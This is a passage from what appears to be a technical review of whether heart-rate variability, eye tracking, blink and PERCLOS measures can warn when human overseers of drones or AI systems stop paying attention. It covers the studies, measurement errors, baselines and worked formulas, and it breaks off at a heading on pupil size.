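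Haze affected neither the scores nor the workload ratings, but pupils were 0.19 mm smaller in hazy trials. Hoepf and colleagues measured the hazy scene as nearly twice as bright as the clear one. This extra light affected pupil size about three-quarters as much as a second target did. An overseer who switches from a dark window to a white document could therefore seem to relax even though the work has not changed.

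Differences between people were larger still. The study's standard errors imply that the standard deviation of heart-rate variability between participants was about three times the average change caused by the second rider. For pupil size, the ratio was about six. A single threshold for everyone would therefore mostly pick out people whose readings are always high or low. A builder needs to compare each person with their own baseline and decide when to record it.

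Sarmento, Rehder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison Between Baseline and Recovery ECG Data*, examined whether the resting reference should be recorded before or after a task. They recorded 24 volunteers at rest for five minutes before and after two simulated drone missions, and could use the data from 21. They present the study as one of heart-rate variability and cognitive load, but the results they show are heart rates, and they compare the two rest periods with each other rather than with flying. On average, heart rate was slightly lower and steadier after the missions. They suggest that the volunteers may have been excited or nervous beforehand, and recommend using the later recording as the reference.

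The average hides differences between individuals, with heart rate significantly higher before the missions in 11 people and after them in nine. These differences are probably less certain than the tests suggest, because each 30-second window shared 25 seconds of data with the next. Even so, two resting recordings from the same person on the same day can give noticeably different baselines. A recording made after a shift also can't provide the baseline for live warnings during that shift, though one from an earlier day might.

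More studies have examined eye measures. *Eye-tracking analysis to assess the mental load of unmanned aerial system operators* (Russo, Cardoso Junior and Villani, 2025) reviewed 26 studies, including some from other parts of aviation because few dealt with drone operators alone. Pupil size changed with workload fairly often. Coyne and colleagues, for example, found that the pupils of student naval pilots and flight officers widened under high workload, while their fixation length and gaze spread did not change significantly. Monfort and colleagues combined pupil size, gaze spread and other measures to classify the workload of 20 people minute by minute, with 78% accuracy.

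Some other results in the review are less encouraging. Singh and colleagues reached 75% accuracy with 14 volunteers, but accuracy fell considerably under conditions closer to real use, which they attributed to signals drifting over time. In a demonstration by Lim and colleagues with one pilot, heart-rate variability followed the number of circuits flown rather than how demanding each phase of the flight was. A single pilot is weak evidence, but SDNN in the Duval study may similarly have followed the order of tasks. Such drift is a serious problem for a warning system because a vigilance decrement also develops over time. A signal that changes steadily through a shift could be mistaken for declining attention even if the person attended well throughout.

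### Supervising several drones

A pilot flying by hand soon notices a lapse in attention because the aircraft drifts off course, but someone supervising several automated drones may not need to act for many minutes. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) describes Warm and colleagues' argument that automation moves operators from active control to monitoring, which makes a vigilance decrement more likely however good the display is. Hancock attributes the decrement to how experimenters set up their vigils and would expect less of a problem in real work. Wohleber also cites a 2005 drone study by Gunn and colleagues that found a decrement.

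Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, studied what operators do when very little happens. Participants supervised a group of simulated vehicles for four hours, and the system prompted them for input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half of the time.

*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty people each supervised four vehicles that searched for and tracked targets. They worked in groups of three in a mock control room, with snacks, magazines and internet access. Hart classified their behaviour from video. On average they spent 34% of the time watching or using the display and doing nothing else, 22% watching it while doing something else, such as eating, and 44% not paying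 attention to it. The share of undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

The required work took up 1.87% of the session, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. People spent 11.4% of the time using the system, about 27 minutes, and this hardly depended on how often it prompted them. They had invented extra work, such as new searches and changes to the vehicles' schedules. Hart takes this to mean that people are uncomfortable with very low workloads. An employer therefore cannot work out how busy an overseer is from the duties on paper.

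Distraction did less harm than one might expect. Cummings and colleagues report that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best performer scored 1% below the winner while regularly switching between the task and other things. Cummings and colleagues put this person's distraction at almost a third of the session, but another paper from the same laboratory gives about 45%. People also generally responded faster to the system's prompts as the hours passed, even though their attention was falling. In Hart's analysis, more undivided attention was associated with better performance, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

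An alarm for distraction would have interrupted some of the best operators many times. But they could look away and still perform well partly because the system alerted them with messages and a blinking button. An unflagged AI error triggers no such alert. The performance scores also measured how many targets people found and destroyed, and how quickly, but not whether they noticed the automation's mistakes. Cummings told MIT News that the question is whether people can be attentive enough "at the right time".

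The 44% figure also isn't necessarily typical of the job. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues ran a similar four-hour simulation with nine students, who were distracted only 12% of the time. These students scored below average on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom. With so few people, it's hard to say how much of the difference came from personality, but one group's results may be a poor guide to how another copes with a quiet shift.

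None of this shows whether eye or heart sensors would have detected the distraction, because the researchers judged attention from video. Video can also miss distraction, since someone who stared at the display while thinking about something else would have counted as fully attentive.

In a study summarised by Russo and colleagues, Foroughi and colleagues came closer to measuring missed errors. They recorded the eye movements of 73 students monitoring a nearly perfect automated system. Only 34% of the students noticed when the automation overlooked a target, while 67% noticed when it raised a false alarm. Those who caught the false alarm had a more complex scanning pattern in the two minutes around the failure and looked longer at the relevant video feed. That period includes time after the failure, so the students may have looked around more because they had noticed something wrong. In that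 case, their gaze would not have given advance warning.

### Why a workload reading is not a vigilance reading

People may blink more when their work is easier or when they are becoming less engaged, so an alarm that responded to a rising blink rate would treat comfortable and disengaged operators alike. In the Air Force study, people tended to blink more often when tracking one rider than when tracking two, and they scored much higher with one. Russo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roy and colleagues in which five volunteers operated a simulated drone for a prolonged period. Over time, the volunteers blinked more and made fewer fixations, and slower responses went with fewer fixations. Roy and colleagues interpreted these changes as declining engagement.

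Hoepf and colleagues posted the best scores on a whiteboard to encourage competition, and participants said that this kept them from losing interest. Keeping them engaged was sensible in a study of workload, because boredom would confuse the results. But it means that low readings came from motivated people doing an easy version of the task, so the study could not show what the same signals look like when someone stops paying attention, which is what a warning system has to detect.

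High readings are ambiguous as well. The experts in the Duval study had their widest pupils in the slalom but flew almost as well as before, so they were apparently working harder and coping. Someone else with the same reading might be overloaded and about to miss something. The reading could also come from unrelated mental effort, such as a private worry or an absorbing message. A person can therefore oversee well or badly at any level of workload.

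| Workload reading | An overseer likely to catch the error | An overseer likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Skilled, finding the work easy | Bored or disengaged |
| High | Working hard and coping | Overloaded, or absorbed in something else |

Suppose an overseer is attentive during three-quarters of the quiet periods in a shift and inattentive during the rest. A sensor that responds only to task demands will give a low reading in all of them. If low readings set off the alarm, it will be right one time in four, which is no better than interrupting the overseer at random during quiet periods, however accurately the sensor measures workload.

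Recording the task's demands alongside the signals should reduce the ambiguity. If an operator's readings drift downwards while the number of drones and the pace of events stay the same, the cause can't be an easier task. It could still be practice, which makes a task feel less demanding, or slow bodily changes unrelated to attention. To tell these apart, a builder has to check the readings against whether the operator detects events.

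Another approach is to estimate what an operator has noticed instead of measuring workload. Russo and colleagues describe a system by Schwerd and Schulte that used gaze to estimate which information 15 people in a flight simulator had taken in. It predicted with 83.9% accuracy whether they would answer questions about the situation correctly, but it produced many false positives. For an overseer, this kind of estimate would be more relevant than a workload score, although a person can look at an error and still judge it correct.

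## Recording and interpreting heart-rate variability

Heart sensors can record throughout a shift without interrupting anyone. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, ten of which used heart measures. But in some of the drone studies, HRV seemed to follow practice or the passing of time rather than workload. To interpret such changes, a builder needs to know what alters the interval between heartbeats and how a sensor can mismeasure it.

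### The vagus nerve and breathing

A small group of cells called the sinoatrial node sets the heart's rhythm. In a typical 40-year-old, these cells alone would produce a beat every 600 milliseconds (ms), or 100 beats a minute. Sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for exertion, speed the heart up, while parasympathetic nerves slow it down, mainly through the vagus nerve. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) gives typical figures for a person at rest. Sympathetic activity shortens the interval between beats by 35 ms and vagal activity lengthens it by 280 ms, so the heart beats every 845 ms, or 71 times a minute.

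The brainstem sends weaker vagal signals to the heart as a person breathes in, which shortens the intervals between beats, and stronger signals as the person breathes out, which lengthens them. Physiologists call this pattern respiratory sinus arrhythmia. The heart responds to the vagus nerve within the same beat or the next one, which is quick enough to follow breathing. It responds to sympathetic nerves only after a delay of about 1.7 seconds, and only to slow changes in their activity. Rapid variation from one beat to the next therefore comes mostly from vagal activity.

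Heart rate also varies in a slower rhythm because blood pressure rises and falls slightly about once every ten seconds. A reflex called the baroreflex slows the heart when pressure is high and speeds it up when pressure is low.

Heart-rate variability reflects attention only indirectly. Some of the brain areas that help people control their thoughts and emotions also influence the vagus nerve, and mental effort tends to reduce vagal activity. But a deep breath or a change of posture alters the heartbeat through the same nerve.

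### SDNN, RMSSD and the frequency measures

The two simplest measures of HRV need only a list of the intervals between normal beats. If there are n intervals, and RRᵢ is the i-th of them, then:

SDNN = √[ Σ (RRᵢ − mean RR)² ÷ (n − 1) ]

RMSSD = √[ Σ (RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² ÷ (n − 1) ]

SDNN measures how far the intervals spread around their average, whatever order they come in, so it includes both slow and fast changes. RMSSD compares each interval with the next, so it mainly reflects fast, vagal changes.

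Five intervals of 800, 850, 790, 840 and 820 ms have a mean of 820 ms, and their squared distances from the mean add up to 2,600. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives an SDNN of 25.5 ms. The successive differences are 50, −60, 50 and −20, and their squares add up to 9,000. The same steps then give an RMSSD of 47.4 ms.

If the sensor misses the beat between the second and third intervals, it records one interval of 1,640 ms instead of two, and RMSSD jumps to about 670 ms. Splitting the long interval in half to correct this removes real variation and leaves RMSSD far too low.

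| Recording | Intervals (ms) | SDNN (ms) | RMSSD (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800, 850, 790, 840, 820 | 25.5 | 47.4 |
| One beat missed | 800, 1,640, 840, 820 | 410 | 670 |
| Long interval split in half | 800, 820, 820, 840, 820 | 14.1 | 17.3 |

Frequency measures separate the variation by how fast it repeats. High-frequency (HF) power measures variation that repeats 0.15 to 0.40 times a second, which matches 9 to 24 breaths a minute. Low-frequency (LF) power measures slower variation, which repeats 0.04 to 0.15 times a second and includes the ten-second blood-pressure rhythm.

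Many studies also report the ratio of LF to HF power. Billman (2013) recounts in *The LF/HF ratio does not accurately measure cardiac sympatho-vagal balance* that Pagani and colleagues proposed the ratio assuming that HF power reflects parasympathetic activity and LF power mainly sympathetic activity, so a high ratio would mean that sympathetic activity dominates.

Experiments with drugs that block one set of nerves contradict the assumption about LF power. Quigley and colleagues report that blocking parasympathetic activity removes all the variation above 0.15 cycles a second and about three-quarters of the variation below it. Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context* that blocking only the sympathetic nerves does not consistently reduce LF power. In people sitting upright at rest, which is close to an overseer's usual position,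 *A focus on the assessment of the autonomic function* attributes LF power mainly to parasympathetic activity and the baroreflex.

The ratio also assumes that one set of nerves becomes less active as the other becomes more active, but activity in both can rise or fall together. *Everything Hertz* adds that there may be no mathematical basis for comparing LF with HF power, although changes in one of them within the same person are meaningful. Malliani, Pagani and others have defended the ratio, and it remains common. The effect of breathing alone seems reason enough to leave it out of a warning system. If an overseer slows from 12 breaths a minute to 8, the breathing rhythm moves from the HF band into the LF band, and the ratio rises sharply even if the balance between the nerves has not changed.

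### Choices that affect the reading

A chest strap detects the heart's electrical signal, which peaks sharply at every beat. A watch shines light into the skin to detect the pulse of blood reaching the wrist. That pulse has a rounder peak, and its timing also depends on the arteries it has passed through, so equal intervals between heartbeats can look unequal at the wrist. Quigley and colleagues describe the agreement between the two methods as good to acceptable at rest but worse during physical activity. Ghazzal and colleagues report that some watches agree fairly well with an electrocardiogram on SDNN but only moderately on RMSSD. People find watches more comfortable, which matters over a whole shift, but a strap is probably the better choice for measuring RMSSD in someone who types all day.

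**Window length.** Software calculates HRV over a stretch of time called a window. Five minutes is standard for RMSSD, but Ghazzal and colleagues say that one or two minutes, and sometimes 30 seconds, can give similar values at rest. SDNN depends more on window length, so a two-minute value is not comparable with a five-minute one.

A longer window also delays the alarm. Suppose an overseer's RMSSD rises abruptly from 40 to 50 ms, and the alarm is set to sound at 45 ms. It sounds after about 28 seconds with a continuously updated one-minute window, and after about two minutes and 20 seconds with a five-minute window. Either would have been too slow to catch the Tempe operator's final glance down, which lasted about five seconds, so HRV could at best warn of a state that lasts for minutes.

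Shorter measurement windows show changes in heart-rate variability sooner, but recording errors distort them more. For someone with the average beat-to-beat interval and RMSSD of the worked example, one undetected beat raises RMSSD from 47 ms to about 77 ms over a five-minute window, and to about 145 ms over a one-minute window.

False extra beats are easy to repair, because adding the two short intervals restores the true one. Quigley and colleagues prefer to find a missed beat in the original recording and mark it by hand. The next best method is to estimate its position from neighbouring beats, and the last resort is to split the interval. Some odd intervals are real, because a heartbeat can start outside the sinoatrial node and come early. If an early beat resets the heart's rhythm, the analyst has to discard that part of the recording.

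Quigley and colleagues recommend that a person check the automatic corrections, but this would take too long for a live alarm. A system could instead count the corrected beats and withhold its reading when there are too many. Heavy correction tends to lower RMSSD, as the split interval did. HRV also usually falls with mental effort, so an overseer who fidgets and disturbs the strap could appear to be concentrating harder.

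**A personal baseline.** Each overseer, like each drone operator, needs a personal HRV baseline. Ghazzal and colleagues note that a single measurement mostly reflects a person's state at that moment, so a baseline should draw on several days. It should also come from ordinary work, because starting a task can itself change HRV. Little is known about how one person's HRV varies across repeated sessions of mental work. *Longitudinal Modulation of Heart Rate Variability During Progressive Cognitive Load* notes that most studies have recorded only one session.

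Laboratories strictly control breathing, posture, caffeine and time of day. For *Enhanced cardiac vagal tone in mental fatigue*, Matuz, van der Linden and colleagues (2021) started sessions between 9:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. and asked participants to avoid caffeine, alcohol and tiring activity beforehand. They checked sleep with a motion sensor and took resting recordings with participants' feet flat on the floor and knees at a right angle.

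An employer can't reasonably impose such rules on a shift, but a builder can record most of these influences. Software can estimate breathing rate from the chest-strap signal, as Duval and colleagues' drone system did. A log can show when an overseer stood up, drank coffee or took a call (talking changes breathing). SDNN and HF power are normally higher at night than during the day, so a 3 p.m. reading is best compared with the same person's readings at that hour on other days. Short sleep lowers both measures, and recovery can take several nights, so a baseline recorded during a week of short sleep could make the following week's normal readings look unusually high.

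### Who will decline, and when

McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, examined how RMSSD changes during a vigil much like Mackworth's. They analysed data from 32 university students and staff, 28 of them women, who watched pictures of a simulated pressure gauge, each shown for a fifth of a second. The needle usually pointed straight up, but in one picture in ten it pointed 2.5 degrees clockwise of vertical, and the participant had to press a key. Some people saw 15 pictures a minute and others about 50. Participants rested for five minutes, watched for half an hour, took a break of nearly six minutes, and watched for ten more minutes.

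On average, people became slightly worse at telling the two needle positions apart. On A, a measure that serves the same purpose as d′, the slow group's score fell from 0.94 in the first ten-minute period to 0.91 in the third, and the fast group's fell from 0.86 to 0.84. But between a third and two-thirds of the participants improved over that time, depending on whether McGarry and colleagues judged improvement by accuracy or speed.

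McGarry and colleagues calculated RMSSD for each five-minute period and removed one person whose values were nearly impossible. They then fitted a growth curve model, which estimates a trend for each person and an average for the group. Differences between people's average levels accounted for 83% of the variance in RMSSD (on a logarithmic scale), leaving 17% for changes over time within a person. By the model's estimates, 95% of similar people would have a resting RMSSD between 11 and 65 ms.

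Average RMSSD did not change significantly in any part of the session, but individuals showed large changes in opposite directions. When the task began, the model's 95% range for individual changes ran from a fall of about 39% to a rise of about 84%. RMSSD also rose in some people and fell in others during the last ten minutes of the half-hour watch and when they returned from the break.

People with a larger decrement had a higher resting RMSSD before the task, a steeper drop in RMSSD when they started it, and a steeper drop when they stopped for the break. McGarry and colleagues found no relation between the decrement and the trend in RMSSD during the watch itself. RMSSD did not differ significantly with the rate at which pictures appeared or with any slowing of people's responses.

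In the model, a person with an average decrement has a resting RMSSD of about 27 ms, which rises by about 6% when the task starts. A person whose decrement is one standard deviation larger has a resting RMSSD of about 32 ms, which falls by about 7%. The two differ by only about 5% during the task, so the first two relations are mostly one finding, that people who declined more had a higher RMSSD at rest but not much higher during the task. The third relation can't serve as a warning because it appears only after the watch is over.

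These results are tentative because the analysis was exploratory and adding the decrement raised the share of variance that the model explained only from 3.9% to 8.1%. The link between a high resting RMSSD and a larger decrement was also surprising, since other research links high resting RMSSD to better control of thoughts and emotions. A relation during the watch could still exist, although none was found. With 31 people, a modest one could easily go undetected, and McGarry and colleagues measured accuracy over ten-minute blocks, which may have been too coarse.

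Even if the results hold up, they concern whose attention will decline, and an alarm has to detect when it does. McGarry and colleagues suggest measuring vagal activity before a vigil to predict how well someone will perform, or moving people to other work if that activity drops rapidly at the start. Either approach might help a manager plan a rota, but would not show that an overseer who was attentive at two o'clock had stopped paying attention by three.

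When a study pools data from several people, differences between them can easily be mistaken for changes within each person. For example, overseer P might have an RMSSD of 60 ms all day and miss 40 of 100 errors, while overseer Q has an RMSSD of 25 ms all day and misses 10 of 100. The average RMSSD just beforehand would be 53 ms for the 50 missed errors and 39 ms for the 150 caught errors. RMSSD therefore appears to rise before a miss, even though neither person's RMSSD changed. An alarm set to sound above 45 ms would sound continuously for P and never for Q.

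Comparing each person's readings before missed errors with their own readings before caught errors avoids this mistake. Conversely, a signal could change reliably before each person's misses and still be useless for choosing between people, because their usual levels differ so much.

RMSSD may not predict who will do badly in other settings. In *Effects of overnight military training and acute battle stress*, a study of soldiers in simulated urban combat, having high or low RMSSD did not predict errors or speed on a test of sustained attention.

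### Whether HRV rises or falls

Designers of an alarm also need to know whether a rise or a fall in HRV is the warning sign. Vagal activity usually decreases when people make an effort, so HRV should fall under load, as it did when drone operators tracked a second target. If inattention means that effort is slackening, HRV should rise instead, and researchers have found both rises and falls.

*Heart rate variability and cognitive processing* (Luque-Casado, Perales and colleagues, 2016) reports a fall in heart-rate variability among people given a reaction-time test, a task of judging how long signals lasted, and a memory task. Luque Casado's thesis, *Relación entre ejercicio físico y función cognitiva* (2016), gives a fuller account, describing 24 male students who spent 12 minutes on each task. In the first four minutes, RMSSD, a measure of heart-rate variability, averaged 82 ms in the reaction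 test, 80 ms in the duration task and 69 ms in the memory task, which the students rated the most demanding.

The students also did an easy version of each task, with the same timing, in which they responded only to a rare green signal. They rated the easy versions far less demanding, but their RMSSD was about the same as in the hard versions. Luque-Casado and colleagues conclude that HRV responds mainly to the need to keep attending, whatever else the task involves. This is encouraging for using HRV to monitor vigilance, but the experiment did not directly vary the need to keep attending.

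RMSSD also dropped after the first four minutes of a task and then stayed roughly level. The study did not test whether performance declined at the same time, so the drop could equally reflect continued effort. In an earlier experiment, Luque-Casado, Zabala and colleagues (*Cognitive Performance and Heart Rate Variability*, 2013) found a similar fall over time only in the less physically fit of two groups.

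Pattyn and colleagues (2008), in *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement*, found the opposite during a long visual search task. After 30 minutes, participants responded more slowly. Over the session, their hearts slowed and the heart-rate variation linked to breathing increased. Participants described feeling bored rather than hard at work, and Pattyn and colleagues took the results as clear support for the underload account of the vigilance decrement.

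Matuz and colleagues observed HRV both falling and rising in one experiment. Twenty students played a nightclub doorkeeper who had to remember which door and password the guest two places earlier had used. They did this for about an hour and a half without a break, while another 21 students watched documentaries. When the work began, vagal measures of HRV fell in the doorkeepers compared with the film watchers. These measures then rose steadily through the session, and people whose RMSSD rose more also reported more fatigue (a correlation of 0.51).

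That rise in RMSSD would have been a poor warning of declining attention. A combined score for accuracy and speed improved over the first three of five blocks and then held steady, so people interrupted because their RMSSD was rising would often have been performing as well as before. There were some signs of strain, as response times became more erratic and the score improved after a break. But RMSSD rose further during the break, so it increased with both growing fatigue and rest. Some HRV measures also rose in the film watchers, though by less, which suggests that sitting still for a long time accounts for part of the effect.

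The French aerospace research centre ONERA and the aircraft maker Airbus tested HRV in a task closer to overseeing an AI system. In *Physiological Markers of Vigilance Variation in a Supervisory Task*, Maille, Salomone and colleagues (2022) first gave eight people a 30-minute reaction-time test. SDNN, calculated over two-minute windows, rose during the test, and including it improved a statistical model of the reaction times. But reactions did not slow significantly, so the test gives little evidence that vigilance was falling as SDNN rose.

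Nine other people then supervised a simulated autopilot. They entered new headings, speeds and altitudes, checked that the autopilot followed them, and watched for squares that changed colour and gauges that left their normal range. There were 16 of these alarms in 48 minutes, with periods of rare alarms alternating with periods of frequent ones. SDNN again rose over the session, and people reported more fatigue afterwards.

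Maille and colleagues interpret this as a sign of falling vigilance, but acknowledge that they could not easily relate performance to vigilance in this task. Their evidence that vigilance fell is therefore the time that had passed and the participants' reports of fatigue. SDNN was also higher in the periods with frequent alarms than in the quieter periods before them. They attribute these changes to the changing difficulty of the task, but HRV usually falls when a task gets harder. Reaching for the touchscreen more often may have contributed to the higher SDNN.

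Session length might explain some of the conflict, since the fall in the 2016 study came within 12 minutes and the rises came in sessions of half an hour or more. Perhaps people try hard at first and less hard later. But in *Heart Rate Variability and Cognitive Function Following a Multi-Vitamin and Mineral Supplementation*, RMSSD was 16–18% lower at the end of a long session, and reactions had slowed, whichever supplement people had taken. In *Comparing two relaxation procedures to ease fatigue in multiple sclerosis*, patients' reactions slowed during a vigilance task while neither SDNN nor RMSSD changed.

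How people respond to a long task may affect their HRV more than the task's length does. HRV could fall in someone who notices their attention slipping and tries harder, and rise in someone who gives in to boredom, though both might miss the same error. This would fit the opposite individual trends in the gauge study, but McGarry and colleagues did not measure effort, so they could not test this explanation.

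A builder therefore can't use published averages to decide whether the alarm should respond to a rise or a fall in heart-rate variability. The builder would need records of the errors that the particular overseer caught and missed, and the right direction might differ between the busy and quiet hours of one shift. An alarm that responded to a large change in either direction would avoid this choice, but it would also go off when the overseer rested or started a harder task.

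## Recording and interpreting gaze, blinks and pupil size

An eye tracker can register a change in an overseer's state within a fraction of a second, far sooner than HRV can. But a builder still has to infer from the gaze, eyelids and pupils whether the overseer is drowsy, distracted or thinking hard, and some of these inferences are much more reliable than others.

### How a camera finds the gaze

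Most eye trackers film the eye under invisible infrared light. According to the review *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026), they follow the pupil and the reflection of the light on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the camera image while the reflection stays almost still, so the pupil's position relative to the reflection indicates where the eye is pointing. The tracker needs calibration to convert this into a position on a screen. The person looks at several dots in known places, often five, and the software matches each dot to an eye position.

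The tracker then produces a stream of gaze points, which software groups into fixations and saccades. Van Orden, Jung and Makeig (2000), in *Combined eye activity measures accurately estimate changes in sustained visual task performance*, used a tracker that took 60 images a second. A fixation began when six successive points, covering a tenth of a second, lay close together. It ended when the average of the latest three points was more than one degree away (about a centimetre on a screen at 60 cm), or when a blink lasted longer than 200 ms. Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, counted a fixation when gaze stayed within a 50-pixel radius for at least 30 ms. A 50 ms pause could therefore be a fixation only under the second rule, so fixation counts from different systems are hard to compare.

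A saccade is the eye's jump between two fixations. Saccades tend to slow down as people tire, but many last only a few hundredths of a second. Van Orden and colleagues had to leave out saccade speed because their camera, at 60 images a second, recorded too few images of the jump to measure it.

They detected blinks from the pupil, which the eyelid covers during a blink. They counted a blink when the visible pupil shrank to 35% or less of its usual diameter for at least 83 ms (five images). They ignored anything shorter because the tracker often loses the eye for a moment.

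### Glasses, screen-mounted trackers and webcams

| | Glasses | Screen-mounted tracker | Webcam |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Gaze within a video of the scene | Gaze position on the screen | Rough gaze position on the screen |
| Pupil size | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Common failure | The frame slips on the nose | The person leans or turns out of range | The room is too dark or the head moves |
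| Plausible use | A control room with several displays | Approvals or reviews on one screen | Noticing that someone has turned away |

Wearable trackers are usually less accurate than fixed ones, and they need an extra step to identify what the person is looking at, as in Duval and colleagues' drone system. A webcam costs an employer almost nothing, but it has no infrared light, so software has to estimate gaze from the appearance of the eyes. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* describes a comparison by Van Boxtel and colleagues in which webcams recorded about 14 gaze points a second and a laboratory tracker about 430. Both showed the same differences between groups of people, but these appeared 500 to 800 ms later in the webcam data. That delay hardly matters for noticing that an overseer has turned away, but it is too long for matching a glance to a particular line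 of code.

Calibration can be quite loose. *Cross‐Modality Treatment Generalization in Sentence Comprehension in Aphasia* repeated a webcam calibration only if the estimated gaze was closer to another dot than to the one the person was looking at. With five dots spread over a screen, an estimate could be several centimetres off and still pass. Some participants, who had language difficulties after brain damage, never passed.

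Even a good calibration drifts as people slump, shift their chairs or push up their glasses. A drift of two degrees moves the estimated gaze by about two centimetres at normal viewing distance. This matters little when someone is monitoring six large camera views, but it could shift a code reviewer's recorded gaze by four lines. A builder can check for drift without interrupting the work, because people usually look at what they click on. If the recorded gaze keeps landing two centimetres below the buttons they click, the tracker needs recalibrating.

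Screen glare and spectacles can hide the pupil from the camera. Brightness changes the pupil's size, as the haze did in Hoepf and colleagues' drone study. The pupil also looks smaller when the eye turns away from the camera, so its size can appear to change when a person looks from one side of a wide screen to the other.

Laboratories lose pupil data even when they control light and head movement. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, had participants rest their heads on a chin support, and in their first experiment they enclosed the screen and tracker to keep out other light. They discarded between 14% and 28% of their pupil recordings, depending on the experiment and type of event, because of blinks and missing data. Drowsy people tend to blink more, so the tracker may lose the most data when a warning is most needed.

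Incomplete recordings can still be used. *An automated behavioral measure of mind wandering* (2018) reports that estimating a reader's state from whatever information remained gave better results than discarding the cases with poor gaze data. In a live system, a gap could mean closed eyes, a turned head or a failed tracker. The software should try to record which one occurred, because closed eyes or a turned head should trigger an alarm, while a failed tracker requires a technician.

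### Closed eyes and sleepiness

PERCLOS is the share of time the eyelids are mostly closed, usually defined as covering more than 80% of the eye. Software can calculate it by dividing the number of images with closed eyes by the total number of images, often over one minute. Suppose that in one minute an overseer blinks 15 times, for a tenth of a second each, and their eyes also fall shut three times, for two seconds each. The eyes are closed for 7.5 seconds, so PERCLOS is 12.5%. If the software leaves out the blinks, PERCLOS is 10%.

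Studies measure PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are closed, in different ways. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, found that some studies count an eye as closed when it is 70% or 75% shut, that studies exclude blinks up to a limit ranging from 250 to 500 ms, and that cameras record 2 to 120 images a second. The equipment can change the conclusion. When Jackson and colleagues tested 22 people after a night without sleep, a device taking three images a second showed no rise in PERCLOS, while another device showed a rise in eye closure in the same people.

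The evidence for PERCLOS is strongest in people who have lost a lot of sleep. In 1998, Dinges and colleagues kept ten adults awake for 42 hours and tested how quickly they responded to a signal. PERCLOS tracked their lapses more closely than brain recordings or blink measures. Chua and colleagues found a similar result in 24 people kept awake for 40 hours, although one measure of heart-rate variability did about as well in some comparisons. PERCLOS also rises when people do worse on listening tasks, so missing visual signals while the eyes are closed does not fully explain the connection.

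Milder tiredness is harder to detect. PERCLOS did not change among 41 drivers in a simulator who had lost up to four hours' sleep. In another experiment, 17 drivers aged 50 to 65 strayed more within their lanes after 29 hours awake, but their PERCLOS did not rise. McKinley and colleagues kept ten people awake for up to 28 hours and found no change in PERCLOS during a simulated drone task, although performance suffered. The device they used also failed to show the usual rise in PERCLOS during a simple reaction test, so its readings may have been too erratic.

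A fixed alarm threshold would also be risky. *Driver drowsiness estimation using EEG signals with a dynamical encoder–decoder modeling framework* describes a driver whose PERCLOS reached 90% to 100% in some minutes of fatigued driving, but also reached about 30% when rested. Looking down at a keyboard or phone lowers the upper eyelids, and a camera may record this as eye closure.

PERCLOS therefore seems useful on night shifts, when an overseer may be falling asleep. In one of the sleep-loss experiments that Abe reviewed, it began to rise only after about 18 hours awake, so it would probably give no warning of most errors missed during an ordinary working day.

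### Gaze entropy

Gaze entropy measures, in bits, how evenly a person's gaze is spread over a display. The analyst divides the display into areas and records the share of time the gaze spends in each. If pᵢ is the share for area i, then:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

An overseer who divides their time equally among four camera views spends 0.25 of it on each. Since log₂ 0.25 is −2, each view contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and the total entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four views. Another overseer spends 85% of the time on one view and 5% on each of the others. The first view contributes 0.85 × 0.234 = 0.20 and each of the others 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.216, for a total of 0.85 bits.

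Whether either value is good or bad depends on the task. The overseer with 0.85 bits might be staring blankly at one view or following a vehicle that has started to drift. The one with 2 bits might be checking every view carefully or letting their eyes wander. Findings on skilled people are also mixed. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* cites research in which pilots' gaze entropy decreased as they dealt with in-flight emergencies, and interprets the decrease as more focused scanning. But *Entropy as a Lens*, a study of architects, notes that experts often show higher entropy because they keep returning to many different areas.

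This basic measure, called stationary entropy, ignores the order in which a person looks at things. Transition entropy includes it. If p(j|i) is the chance that the gaze goes next to area j when it leaves area i, then:

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

Someone who checks four views in strict rotation has a stationary entropy of 2 bits but a transition entropy of zero, because each move is completely predictable. If they chose the next view at random from the other three, the transition entropy would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A sudden rise in transition entropy could mean that a methodical overseer has lost track of the task, or that they have seen something odd and are looking for the cause.

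The values also depend on how the analyst divides the screen. If the analyst splits each of the four views into four smaller areas, an even spread of gaze gives 4 bits instead of 2, although the person is doing the same thing. *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* warns that smaller areas also leave many possible transitions with no observations, which makes the estimate unstable. In *Social wayfinding in virtual reality*, researchers divided the scene into 216 areas, which allows more than 46,000 transitions. For some participants, they could not calculate a meaningful value in certain phases because the gaze hardly moved, and the same problem would occur with an overseer who stared at one view.

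A simpler and possibly more useful measure for someone monitoring remote vehicles is the time since they last looked at each view. Software could record this and sound an alarm when a view has gone unwatched for, say, 20 seconds. The overseer would then know where to look next, which they couldn't learn from an entropy score.

### What happens to the pupil during a vigil

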